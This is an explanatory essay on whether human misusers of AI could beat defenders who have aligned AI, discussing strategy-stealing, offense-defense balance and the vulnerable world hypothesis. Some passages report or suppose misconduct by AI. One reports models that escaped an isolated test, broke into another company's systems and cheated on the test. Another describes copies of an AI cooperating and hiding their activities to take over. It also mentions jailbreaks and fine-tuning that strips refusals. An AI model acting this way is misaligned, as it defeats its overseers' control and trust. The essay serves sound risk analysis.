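# Could a human misuser of AI gain a decisive advantage over defenders with aligned AI?

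## The claim and what has to be judged

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they ask. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. If it is capable enough, it may take control away from people altogether, which researchers call AI takeover.

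Many people who estimate these risks think a human misusing a powerful AI system is less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They reason that the human would face opposition from states and companies whose AI systems are at least as powerful and do what their owners want.

In one scenario, a terrorist group downloads an open-weight model and uses it to look for flaws in a power grid's software. Anyone can copy such a model's parameters and run them without the developer's safeguards. The grid's operator, the security firms it hires and the national intelligence service all have newer models and far more computing power. They can look for the same flaws and patch them before the group attacks, while the police try to track the group down. This scenario relies on an assumption called strategy-stealing, which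 is that the majority can also use any plan a rival uses to gain influence.

If the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence instead of the group, the operator needs an AI system of about the same strength to defend the grid and may have none that it can trust. The attacker may itself be the strongest system in the world, and other systems of that strength may have the same fault because they were trained with the same methods. Human supervision is a poor substitute for a trusted AI system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that such supervision stops providing assurance once AI systems surpass people's ability to notice or understand bad behaviour.

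Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, draw a similar contrast. Whether misuse happens depends on people's motives, who has access to the AI, what other resources they have and who is watching them, and a society can influence all of these. A sufficiently powerful system with the goal of disempowering humanity is, by assumption, beyond such influence once its developer releases it. The contrast depends heavily on that assumption, because a misaligned system too weak to overpower society would face much the same defenders as the terrorists do.

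The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have suggested a broader, more hopeful version of the claim, that good people's AI could stop bad AI. The explainer *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says this would work only if someone learns to align the defending system reliably and that system keeps a strong advantage over its opponents. The claim about human misusers is more modest. It assumes that alignment works well enough for defenders to have obedient systems, and it holds only that a human attacker is less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence, so the human could still be very dangerous.

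### The terms

Definitions of misuse differ on who counts as a misuser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This suits a developer deciding whom to keep out, but it omits developers who intend harm themselves. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin) uses a much broader definition, which includes wars, lasting totalitarian rule and even some kinds of social decay, as long as human decisions rather than autonomous AI systems cause them. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two. It includes a company head or a president who uses a leading system against everyone else, but excludes accidents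 and slow decline.

Misalignment, too, has more than one meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage, common among people who worry about takeover, in which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Read literally, that would include a model that faithfully helps a terrorist, which would erase the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Defining misalignment by intent preserves it. An incident of July 2026 counts as misalignment in this sense because it caused real harm that no human misuser had ordered. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information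 there that helped them cheat on the test.

Some cases combine misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

An aligned AI system does what its principal (the person or body it serves) intends, even if those intentions are bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the group whose goals the system should share its "alignment target", which could be the designers, the users or all of humanity. Alignment as such does not protect people outside that group. They grant that alignment would not imply misuse as a matter of definition if the target included every being whose interests count morally. They are less hopeful about practice, because the techniques that align a model with one group's goals also let someone else realign it with other goals.

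Today's commercial models follow their users' instructions, but developers train them to refuse certain requests, so a terrorist has to get past the refusals first. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists three routes: "jailbreaking" a model with prompts that defeat its safeguards, stealing a model, or using an open-weight one. A terrorist could not carry out a long plan with a model that would not obey at all, so alignment helps attackers as well as defenders.

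A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else and keep doing so. The longer term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world completely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move opponents could make.

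A decisive advantage depends on what others have. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Today the others include nuclear powers, so *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race between states to build superintelligence, argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Domination is also harder to achieve than destruction, since a person may be able to cause mass death without any prospect of ruling afterwards.

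The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending on attack. For example, a field where stopping a $1 million attack costs $10 million is offense-dominant, and one where it costs $100,000 is defense-dominant. The same pattern-recognition methods can detect an intruder in a network or help the intruder avoid detection, and *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control AI. The balance can favor attack in one field but not in another, so a conclusion about computing does not carry over to biology.

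### Why the answer matters

The claim is one reason why many estimates put more of the risk on misaligned takeover than on misuse. Martin reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers for the probabilities of five AI risk scenarios and an "other" category. Based on the medians, war, misuse and "other" together made up around 40% of the probability, and takeover scenarios made up most of it. "Other" alone had a median of 20%, which leaves about 20% for war and deliberate misuse combined. The respondents had little confidence in their estimates (a median of 2 out of 7), and the survey predates today's leading AI systems.

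Advice from 80,000 Hours follows a similar ordering. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, recalls that the organization's 2022 article on existential risk from AI highlighted misaligned power-seeking as the main concern. In July 2026 the organization's list of pressing problems had loss of control at the top of its core problems and catastrophic AI misuse further down, among "emerging priorities". But the same list includes extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among the core problems, so some of the worst things a misuser could do rank high under other names.

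80,000 Hours also cites evidence that points the opposite way, a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers about a set of worrying scenarios. About 73% had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share had that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals was not among the five scenarios that concerned researchers most. However, the question did not separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be, so the answers cannot be compared with estimates of catastrophe.

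In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, treats misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power as separate risks and worries "substantially more" about the second. The actors he thinks might seize power are mostly governments and AI companies. The argument that defenders will be better equipped was not meant to cover these actors, which would start with leading AI systems of their own.

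Whether the claim holds also affects decisions about alignment research and the release of open-weight models. If it holds, alignment research both lowers the chance of takeover and gives defenders systems they can rely on. If it fails for some important class of misusers, the same research could make takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse easier, which is the tradeoff that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observes in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that people usually picture terrorists building bioweapons with open models and conclude that release is dangerous. If the misuser is instead a state weapons program, the conclusion may reverse, because the state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, while open models could help defenders.

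### Five questions about any misuser

Ngo's example shows why a single verdict on "misuse" would not help much: the claim may hold for a lone extremist but fail for a head of government. Judging it for a given person or group requires answering five questions in order, because each answer narrows the next.

1. What does the misuser want? Someone who means to rule needs a decisive advantage and has to keep it. Someone who only wants to kill or to wreck does not, and the defenders' superiority has to be judged against that easier aim.

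2. What does the misuser hold? This covers the AI system and the computing power to run it, and also money, laboratories, weapons, followers and legal authority. 80,000 Hours thinks rogue states and terrorists less likely than large companies and major governments to control AI that can invent new weapons of mass destruction. An insider, meaning someone with authorized control over a leading system, begins with what a terrorist would have to steal.

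3. How long does any lead last? Defenders may be ahead of a terrorist group only until a comparable model becomes free to download. A leading state or company can lose its lead too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers cannot stop well-resourced thieves from taking a model's parameters, a huge advantage in capability is unlikely, because competitors with enough skill to use the stolen model can catch up.

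4. Does attack or defense gain more from AI in the field the misuser would choose? The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers whether defensive AI that follows its owners' intent could stop hostile AI capable of taking over the world. It finds the balance uncertain, and so allows for an existential threat even after someone has solved alignment.

5. Will the defenders act? They must have systems that work, notice the attack and be willing and permitted to respond. The same post raises a legal difficulty: the people and companies in charge of a defensive AI have to obey the law and may be liable for what it does, so they might not be allowed to use it against a hostile system even when it is strong enough to win.

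## State the argument premise by premise

People usually put the case for the defenders in a sentence or two, which hides how much they take for granted. In full, it has five premises:

1. Defenders hold most of the resources that matter, including AI systems, computing power, money, laboratories and weapons.
2. Their AI systems are aligned, so these resources really do work for them.
3. Any strategy for gaining influence that is open to the misuser is open to them too.
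4. They use it in time.
5. The two sides compete for shares of a fixed total, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

If all five premises hold, the misuser can expect to end up with roughly the share of influence they started with. For a terrorist group, that share is tiny and far too small to be a decisive advantage.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the argument forward in 2019 to work out what would happen if misaligned AI systems, rather than human misusers, controlled some of the world's resources and people with aligned AI controlled the rest. The third premise is his strategy-stealing assumption, named after a proof technique in game theory in which one player adopts the other's strategy. He framed the assumption in terms of flexible influence, meaning things like money or computing power that help with almost any goal.

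### From 99% of the resources to 99% of the outcome

Suppose a rival controls 1% of the world's resources and the defenders control the other 99%. The defenders split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group follows the same strategy as the rival. Each of the 100 equally matched groups can expect 1% of the outcome, so the defenders together can expect 99%. Christiano thought the defenders could do even better by joining forces to shut the rival down.

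The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The shares depend on everyone's actions and can also depend on some unknown fact about the world, such as which technology turns out to work. The game is symmetric if a player's share doesn't depend on who the player is.

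Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation if it knows the other side's policy (its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random). This holds whatever the unknown fact is.

The proof has the coalition form *k* − 1 groups of *m* players, where *m* is the number of opponents. Each group independently chooses its actions using the opponents' policy, and any players left over can do as they like. By symmetry, the opponents and each of these groups have the same expected share, *s*. These *k* shares cannot add up to more than 1, so *s* is at most 1/*k*. The coalition gets everything the opponents do not, which is at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

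The guarantee rises in steps, which matters when the two sides are closer in size. A coalition with 66% of the players is just short of two thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no better general guarantee exists, because in some games a coalition just under two thirds cannot get more than half.

It is also a guarantee about averages. If the winner takes everything, an expected share of 1% means a 1% chance of ruling the world. Defenders who could accept losing 1% of the world's wealth to a warlord might feel very differently about a 1% chance of losing everything. These chances add up across misusers, so twenty hostile groups with 0.1% of the resources each could have a 2% chance between them.

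The theorem does not require the world's states and companies to act as one. Taylor describes another game that does depend on coordination, in which every player names a number and the players who chose the most popular one split the prize. With 1,000 numbers to choose from, a majority can privately pick one at random and all name it, which leaves everyone else with at most 0.1% of the prize in expectation. A spy could ruin this plan by learning the number, and Taylor notes that a small coalition probably finds it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The 99-group strategy does not have this weakness, since each group acts independently and needs only as much internal coordination as the rival has. However, each group must be about as competent as the misuser, which would be hard for a small town's water utility.

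### Why a misaligned AI breaks the argument

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and considered a failure of alignment the most important. If nobody knows how to align powerful AI, a misaligned system can apply all its intelligence to its own goals, while people cannot get AI to pursue theirs equally well. People may own 99% of the computers and still be unable to use the strategies those computers could find.

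In 2022, Holden Karnofsky illustrated the danger without assuming superintelligence. He supposed that AI systems had roughly human abilities and could do any job a person can do remotely. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and keep one another in check. He thought this would not help if the AI systems shared goals that people did not have and were willing to work together, because the contest would then be between all the AI systems and all the people.

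Suppose 300 million copies of an AI are running worldwide and a human misuser controls 1% of them. The misuser then has 3 million copies and the defenders have 297 million. If all the copies are instead misaligned and cooperating with each other, the defenders face 300 million and have none of their own. A terrorist can't put the defenders in that position just by having bad intentions, because the defenders' AI would still work for them. The terrorist would have to steal or sabotage those systems, or hide instructions in them while a developer was training them. An insider at a company that supplies much of the world's AI is far better placed to do that.

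Some of Karnofsky's scenario does not depend on misalignment. His AI systems recruit human allies, earn money, hide their activities and build a base that is safe from attack. A human group with obedient AI could try all of this too, but most other AI would be helping to look for the group.

### Alignment helps the misuser too

A misuser needs an obedient AI to carry out any long plan, which requires alignment techniques that work at least for the misuser. If defenders have the same techniques, they should have obedient systems too, so the second premise tends to be true when a human misuser is most capable.

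This inference is only rough, because alignment comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partly aligned system might barely lower the risk of takeover yet still be good enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse. A terrorist may tolerate a system that fails nine times out of ten if the tenth attempt succeeds, but a power grid operator cannot.

In their view, how much alignment research helps misusers depends partly on their access to the model. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can try to jailbreak it. Someone who can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples of their own choosing, can use the developers' methods to make it serve other ends. Methods that alter a model's internal representations require access to its inner workings. Developers have this access, and people who steal a model or use an open-weight one can get it. Training a model to be helpful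 and honest also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Training it to be harmless makes it less useful to them, but a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo that training.

Another premise is that dynamic alignment allows longer and more sophisticated misuse than static alignment. A statically aligned system shares the goals its principal has now, whereas a dynamically aligned one continues to share them as they change. A superhuman system with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might largely succeed. But many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, and whoever can correct a system can also redirect it.

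Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present all this as a plausible tradeoff, but they call the matter speculative and examine only a few techniques.

If their worry is right, it weakens the 99-to-1 argument less than it might seem to. The frightening version of the worry involves a person or small group with a monopoly, or something close to one, on very powerful AI, while the 99-to-1 argument assumes the opposite. If alignment makes every system ten times as useful to its owner, the misuser and the defenders both gain, and the ratio between them stays the same. However, more people will be capable of serious harm, and each of them will be able to do more. That matters most for attacks that depend on reaching a fixed level of skill, such as making a dangerous virus, where being outnumbered is not much of an obstacle.

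### Failures that carry over to human misusers

Some of the other weaknesses on Christiano's list apply less to human misusers than to misaligned AI. A misaligned AI could threaten to kill people without being vulnerable to the same threat, since it has no body and may have copies elsewhere, whereas a human misuser can be killed or arrested. This difference is smaller if the misuser is well hidden or does not mind dying.

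Other weaknesses carry over almost unchanged. A war or a famine can hurt the defenders more than the attacker, and the defenders may have no use for the same weapon. States and companies quarrel, and they follow laws and customs that a terrorist ignores. They may also keep their AI on a short leash, with people approving its decisions, and so react more slowly than someone who lets an AI system act freely. (The researcher Wei Dai raised a related worry, that a system which defers to its users will inherit their mistakes.)

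People also differ in how much they care about the distant future. Someone bent on ruling in thirty years will save and invest while others spend. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss of influence for those who care less, after which the basic dynamics stay the same. That seems right if the misuser is an ordinary extremist with little to invest, but it is less reassuring if the misuser is a wealthy company or a government that can keep this up for decades.

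### Outthinking the misuser instead of copying

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, gives a version of the argument that does not depend on copying. Standard game theory assumes a fixed set of moves that both players know, and it puts no limit on how much they can compute. Barak observes that a much more intelligent player could predict the opponent's strategy, apart from any random choices, and find moves the opponent does not know exist. If intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have far more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely, he thinks many kinds of contest could come to favor defense.

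This fills a gap in Taylor's theorem, which requires the coalition to know the other side's policy. Barak's defenders could work out much of that policy. But each of his conditions can fail. If intelligence rises slowly with computing power, 99 times as much computing power may give the defenders only a little extra foresight. The attacker can also act at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict which of 10,000 towns someone will choose by lottery.

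The condition that defenders use their computing power wisely may be the hardest to meet. Most of the world's AI chips will be used to write software and answer customers, whatever the threat. If defenders own 99% of the computing power but devote a thousandth of it to defense, a misuser who puts all of their 1% into an attack is using about ten times as much as the defenders. An assessment should therefore measure how much computing power each side commits to the contest and how quickly defenders can shift more of theirs to defense.

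Barak is less reassuring about rulers. He worries that unequal access to computing power could turn into unequal political power, as one would expect if computing power decides who wins. Earlier, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he made the bolder claim that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If he is right, the difference in danger between misaligned AI and human misusers is smaller than the usual ranking of risks suggests.

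Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reaches a similar conclusion in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by criticizing a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with sensors and air filters.

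The defenders in his version use different methods from the attacker. They counter a virus with clean air and early detection, and a superhumanly persuasive AI with a slightly weaker one that works for the person the attacker's AI is trying to persuade. This makes the argument more realistic but removes the symmetry that Taylor's proof relies on. Two sides with equal technology may need very different amounts of effort and resources if they use different methods, so equal AI no longer implies an even contest.

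Buterin sets three preconditions for defense: the attacker must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody prepares. The first and third normally hold when the attacker is a terrorist group, which controls neither the police nor the news, but a head of government might control both within their own country.

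Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" of everyone else. He therefore worries about plans in which a single well-meaning project races to superintelligence first, because the rest of the world could not defend itself if that project went bad. He most fears actors close to the military. He also thinks a good chance of partial failure could deter an attacker who is already powerful, but would do little to stop one with nothing to lose. He calls his arguments speculative and accepts that many of the defenses he describes are unlikely to be in place on a short timeline.

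### Objections to the symmetry

Defenders cannot copy a strategy that they have not seen. Taylor acknowledges that even a strategy they have seen may not suit their circumstances. A group can hide a laboratory in a remote valley, but a health ministry gains nothing by hiding one. Taylor suggests treating a strategy as a way of turning one's circumstances into resources, but she leaves open how anyone would infer a strategy in this sense from a rival's behavior.

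The usual reply is that strategy-stealing means the defenders can find an equally good strategy without first seeing the rival's. This reply works well for slow contests, such as building data centers or winning allies, where each side has years to see what works, but badly for a secret attack that is over in a day. The defenders then have to anticipate kinds of attack without knowing the attacker, as a grid operator does when patching a flaw that some unknown group might use. The objection is therefore strongest for methods that no defender has thought of, and it weakens if the defenders have more and better AI searching for such methods.

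A second difficulty is that the misuser might eliminate everyone else first. In Taylor's game, all the players act at once, and no one can remove another player before the prize is shared. But if a single surprise strike could wipe out the other side, an actor with 1% of the resources could end up with all of them. The defenders could in theory strike first, but they would have to know that the enemy existed and where to find it, and a small group is much easier to hide than a country.

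How worrying this is depends on the misuser's aim. A would-be ruler who starts with 1% has to disable every opponent who could retaliate and still have followers and a working economy afterwards. Someone who only wants destruction would shrink the total instead of dividing it, so the premise about shares does not apply to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025) that even with AI alignment solved, some values may be better suited to winning than others. Strategy-stealing works in his first case, where a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian can gather resources in exactly the same way as the AI and use them differently at the end. He then imagines "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, which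 makes no sense for anyone who wanted to use that galaxy. A deal to prevent this waste would not help either, because the locusts want to burn the resources.

Some of Carlsmith's examples apply to the next few decades, though the one about locusts mostly doesn't. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, they have to protect fragile human bodies, and they may lose time to caution and reflection. A dictator who skips safety tests and treats civilians as expendable avoids all of these handicaps, which gives him an advantage over a law-abiding rival.

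How much advantage a misuser would need from ruthlessness depends on their share of the world's resources. A misuser with 1% would compete as if they had about 9% if ruthlessness made each unit of their resources ten times as effective. One with 40% would match the defenders if ruthlessness made their resources only one and a half times as effective. So ruthless values could easily decide a contest between great powers, but they would rarely let a small group win.

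An advantage in growth is more dangerous because it compounds. If the misuser's resources double every year while the defenders' grow by half, a 99-to-1 gap closes in about 16 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice and respond. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such competition, but he finds that frightening too, because anyone powerful enough to impose the limits could become a tyrant.

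Even with these objections, the argument is fairly strong against a small group that wants to rule, but much weaker in other cases. Applying it to a particular misuser still requires checking the premises about resources, alignment, timing and shares, as well as the balance between attack and defense, which replaces the premise about copying once the two sides make different moves.

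## Decide whether the misuser wants control or only destruction

The 99-to-1 argument is about rivals who compete for shares of the world. Someone who wants to rule has to beat every rival able to resist and then keep beating new ones. Suppose a dictator has taken over the world and faces a 5% chance of overthrow each year. His chance of lasting 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. To improve those odds, he needs a lasting advantage over everyone else, which is hard to build from 1% of the world's resources.

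Someone who only wants to destroy needs to succeed once and may not care about surviving. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who wanted control and had to win many contests in a row would have almost no chance against the same defenders.

Being outnumbered is also less of an obstacle to a destroyer, who only needs enough skill and material for the attack. The defenders' extra data centers help only if the defenders can turn them into protection. The offense-defense balance and the likely number of attempts are therefore better guides to a destroyer's chances than the destroyer's share of the world's resources.

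### Two kinds of misuse and their remedies

"Misuse" covers two different threats. In one, weak actors such as terrorists gain new capabilities in a field where attacking is easier than defending. This would be much less worrying if AI helped everyone else defend themselves equally well. In the other, people who are already powerful gain more power over everyone else. A president might use AI to stage a coup and then run a surveillance system that no opposition could survive, or the head of an AI company might use its models to become a dictator.

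Companies can reduce the danger from terrorists by training models to refuse dangerous requests, even when users try to trick them, and by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. These measures do little to stop the head of the company, who may have access to a version that refuses nothing, or a government that takes the company over. Computer security that can keep a foreign state from stealing a model also doesn't stop someone with full authority to use it.

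Openness about what a company's models can do helps more, because it makes a small conspiracy harder to hide. Refusals may also help a little. If the ordinary model won't assist with a coup, the company's head has to ask for the unrestricted version, and the company can require several people to approve the request. Against a government, the remedies are probably political rather than technical.

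The remedies for the two threats can conflict. The surest way to keep a cheap and devastating weapon from terrorists may be to let only one or two governments have the AI that could invent it, but those governments would then have the power to dominate everyone else.

The two threats only roughly match the two aims. A losing dictator may prefer to destroy what he cannot keep, and a small cult may hope to rule.

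### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

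Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but someone would leak the secret or scientists abroad would rediscover it. In his optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the authorities enforce a ban on glass and batteries with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

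The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that nearly everyone abhors.
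- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people mainly want ordinary things such as money and status, but a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

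A weapon can threaten civilization without being very easy to make if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well survive. If it is a disease agent that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few more years in the semi-anarchic default condition.

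The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He was skeptical of the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage, because he had not yet seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. His objection is fair against claims of a gradual trend, but it is less reassuring about black balls, because one could arrive without any earlier trend, much as the atomic bomb did.

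Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor. Because technologies build on one another, he thinks researchers could map which ones lead to which, identify the black balls in advance and avoid them. However, a map good enough to guide regulators could also guide an attacker to the black balls.

### Knowledge, skill and motive

Nearly two decades before Bostrom, the computer scientist Bill Joy raised a similar fear in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to require large facilities. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, so individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

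More than 25 years later, published knowledge has not been enough. Amodei writes that advances in molecular biology have made the materials for biological weapons much easier to get, but that making such a weapon still takes enormous expertise. Some of it is practical know-how that nobody can get from a search engine. A capable AI system could supply this kind of expertise.

Amodei argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. But an AI system that guided an untrained person through each step, and helped when something went wrong, would give the ability to people who have only the motive.

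A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one person in a million would release a plague if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01, or lower if skilled people are less willing than others. If AI gives 100 million people the ability, the expected number is 100.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not remove this danger. He thinks the basic problem is the power ASI would confer, whether or not people control it. Deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Nielsen calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it a "recipe for ruin". An aligned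 system might refuse to reveal such a recipe, but another system could still discover it.

Nielsen expects people to build systems that do not refuse, because armed forces and some open-source developers will want models without restrictions. Removing the restrictions can also be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

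Defenders could still succeed while dangerous knowledge exists if they develop and deploy protection before someone uses it. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his scenario is a version of this, in which institutions respond to each threat as it arises, with help from superintelligence. He thinks this will work in the short term but doubts it will last, because AI may uncover threats faster than institutions can adapt, and some simple weapons may have no affordable defense.

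Nielsen's later essay *Which Future?* (2026) compares aligning a powerful AI system to preventing fires by making "safe" matches. Societies control fire mainly by other means, such as building materials, alarms and fire codes, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. The comparison is more encouraging than Nielsen intends, because it shows that a society can live with a dangerous tool that anyone can carry if it pays for enough protection. But people developed fire codes after many fires, and they might not get a second try after someone uses a recipe for ruin. Nielsen thinks superintelligence is very likely to find such recipes, though nobody has shown that one exists, and he acknowledges that people with other backgrounds have very different intuitions.

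### Blackmail and ruling the survivors

Some misusers might use destruction, or the threat of it, to gain power, as a blackmailer would by threatening mass death unless the world obeyed. Bostrom lists extortionists among the people who would destroy cities in the easy-nukes world, and states have made comparable threats for decades. Nielsen's examples are mutually assured destruction and the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike even if the country's leaders were dead. He regards such threats as a natural result of arms races. He adds that maintaining such a threat in 1960 took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, while bioengineering now makes world-changing destruction plausible for smaller actors with far fewer resources.

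To gain power this way, a blackmailer needs a weapon, a way to prove that it works, and a reason for others to believe he would use it even if it killed him. He must also persuade them that obedience will keep them safe, since people who expect to die anyway have no reason to obey. And he has to keep them from finding and disarming him.

Ruling by blackmail is harder than collecting a ransom. The blackmailer would have to give orders for years, and each order would give the defenders another chance to trace him. He would also lose the advantage of surprise by making the threat, and if he sent a sample to prove that he had a new virus, laboratories could start work on a vaccine. North Korea's experience suggests that the rewards can be limited even for a state. Its nuclear weapons help deter the United States from overthrowing its government, but they have not allowed it to rule South Korea.

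Failed blackmail could still be disastrous. If the defenders refuse, the blackmailer has to back down or carry out the threat, and if two blackmailers make contradictory demands, nobody can satisfy both. The risk of destruction would therefore grow as more people got such weapons, even if none of them could gain control.

An attacker might instead protect their own side and hope to rule whoever was left. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries. According to Nielsen, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo likewise believed they were chosen to survive the apocalypse.

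An attacker who plans to kill most people and control the survivors needs a vaccine, a shelter or some other protection that works, and has to keep it secret until the attack. The attacker's group then has to live through the collapse and control the other survivors. If an attack killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people, 80 million would remain, and a protected group of 1,000 would be outnumbered 80,000 to one. The other survivors might include the crews of nuclear submarines.

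A government could protect far more of its own people, but a larger program is harder to hide, and retaliation would have an obvious target. The plan would be more realistic if retaliation were impossible. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, navies can easily track missile submarines, nobody can detect a launch in time, and whichever side attacks first survives relatively unscathed. If AI gave a state this kind of advantage, destruction could lead to domination, but a cult would still have too few people to govern what was left.

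### Which harms would be permanent

An attack that killed a million people would be one of the worst crimes in history, but it would kill about one person in 8,000, and the world's governments and economies could recover. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated only by something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. Even that falls short of what he calls an existential catastrophe, the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent loss of its future potential.

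Only extinction is sure to be as permanent as a lasting takeover. It may be even more permanent, since people living under a dictator, or possibly under a misaligned AI, might one day regain control. It is harder to judge whether a collapse would be permanent. Survivors would have books and tools to rebuild with, but in the easy-nukes world they would also remember the weapon, and Bostrom expects the danger to return once they could make sheet glass and electricity again. A disaster that left many people alive could also lead to extinction later, through what Nielsen lists as war, broken infrastructure or ecological collapse.

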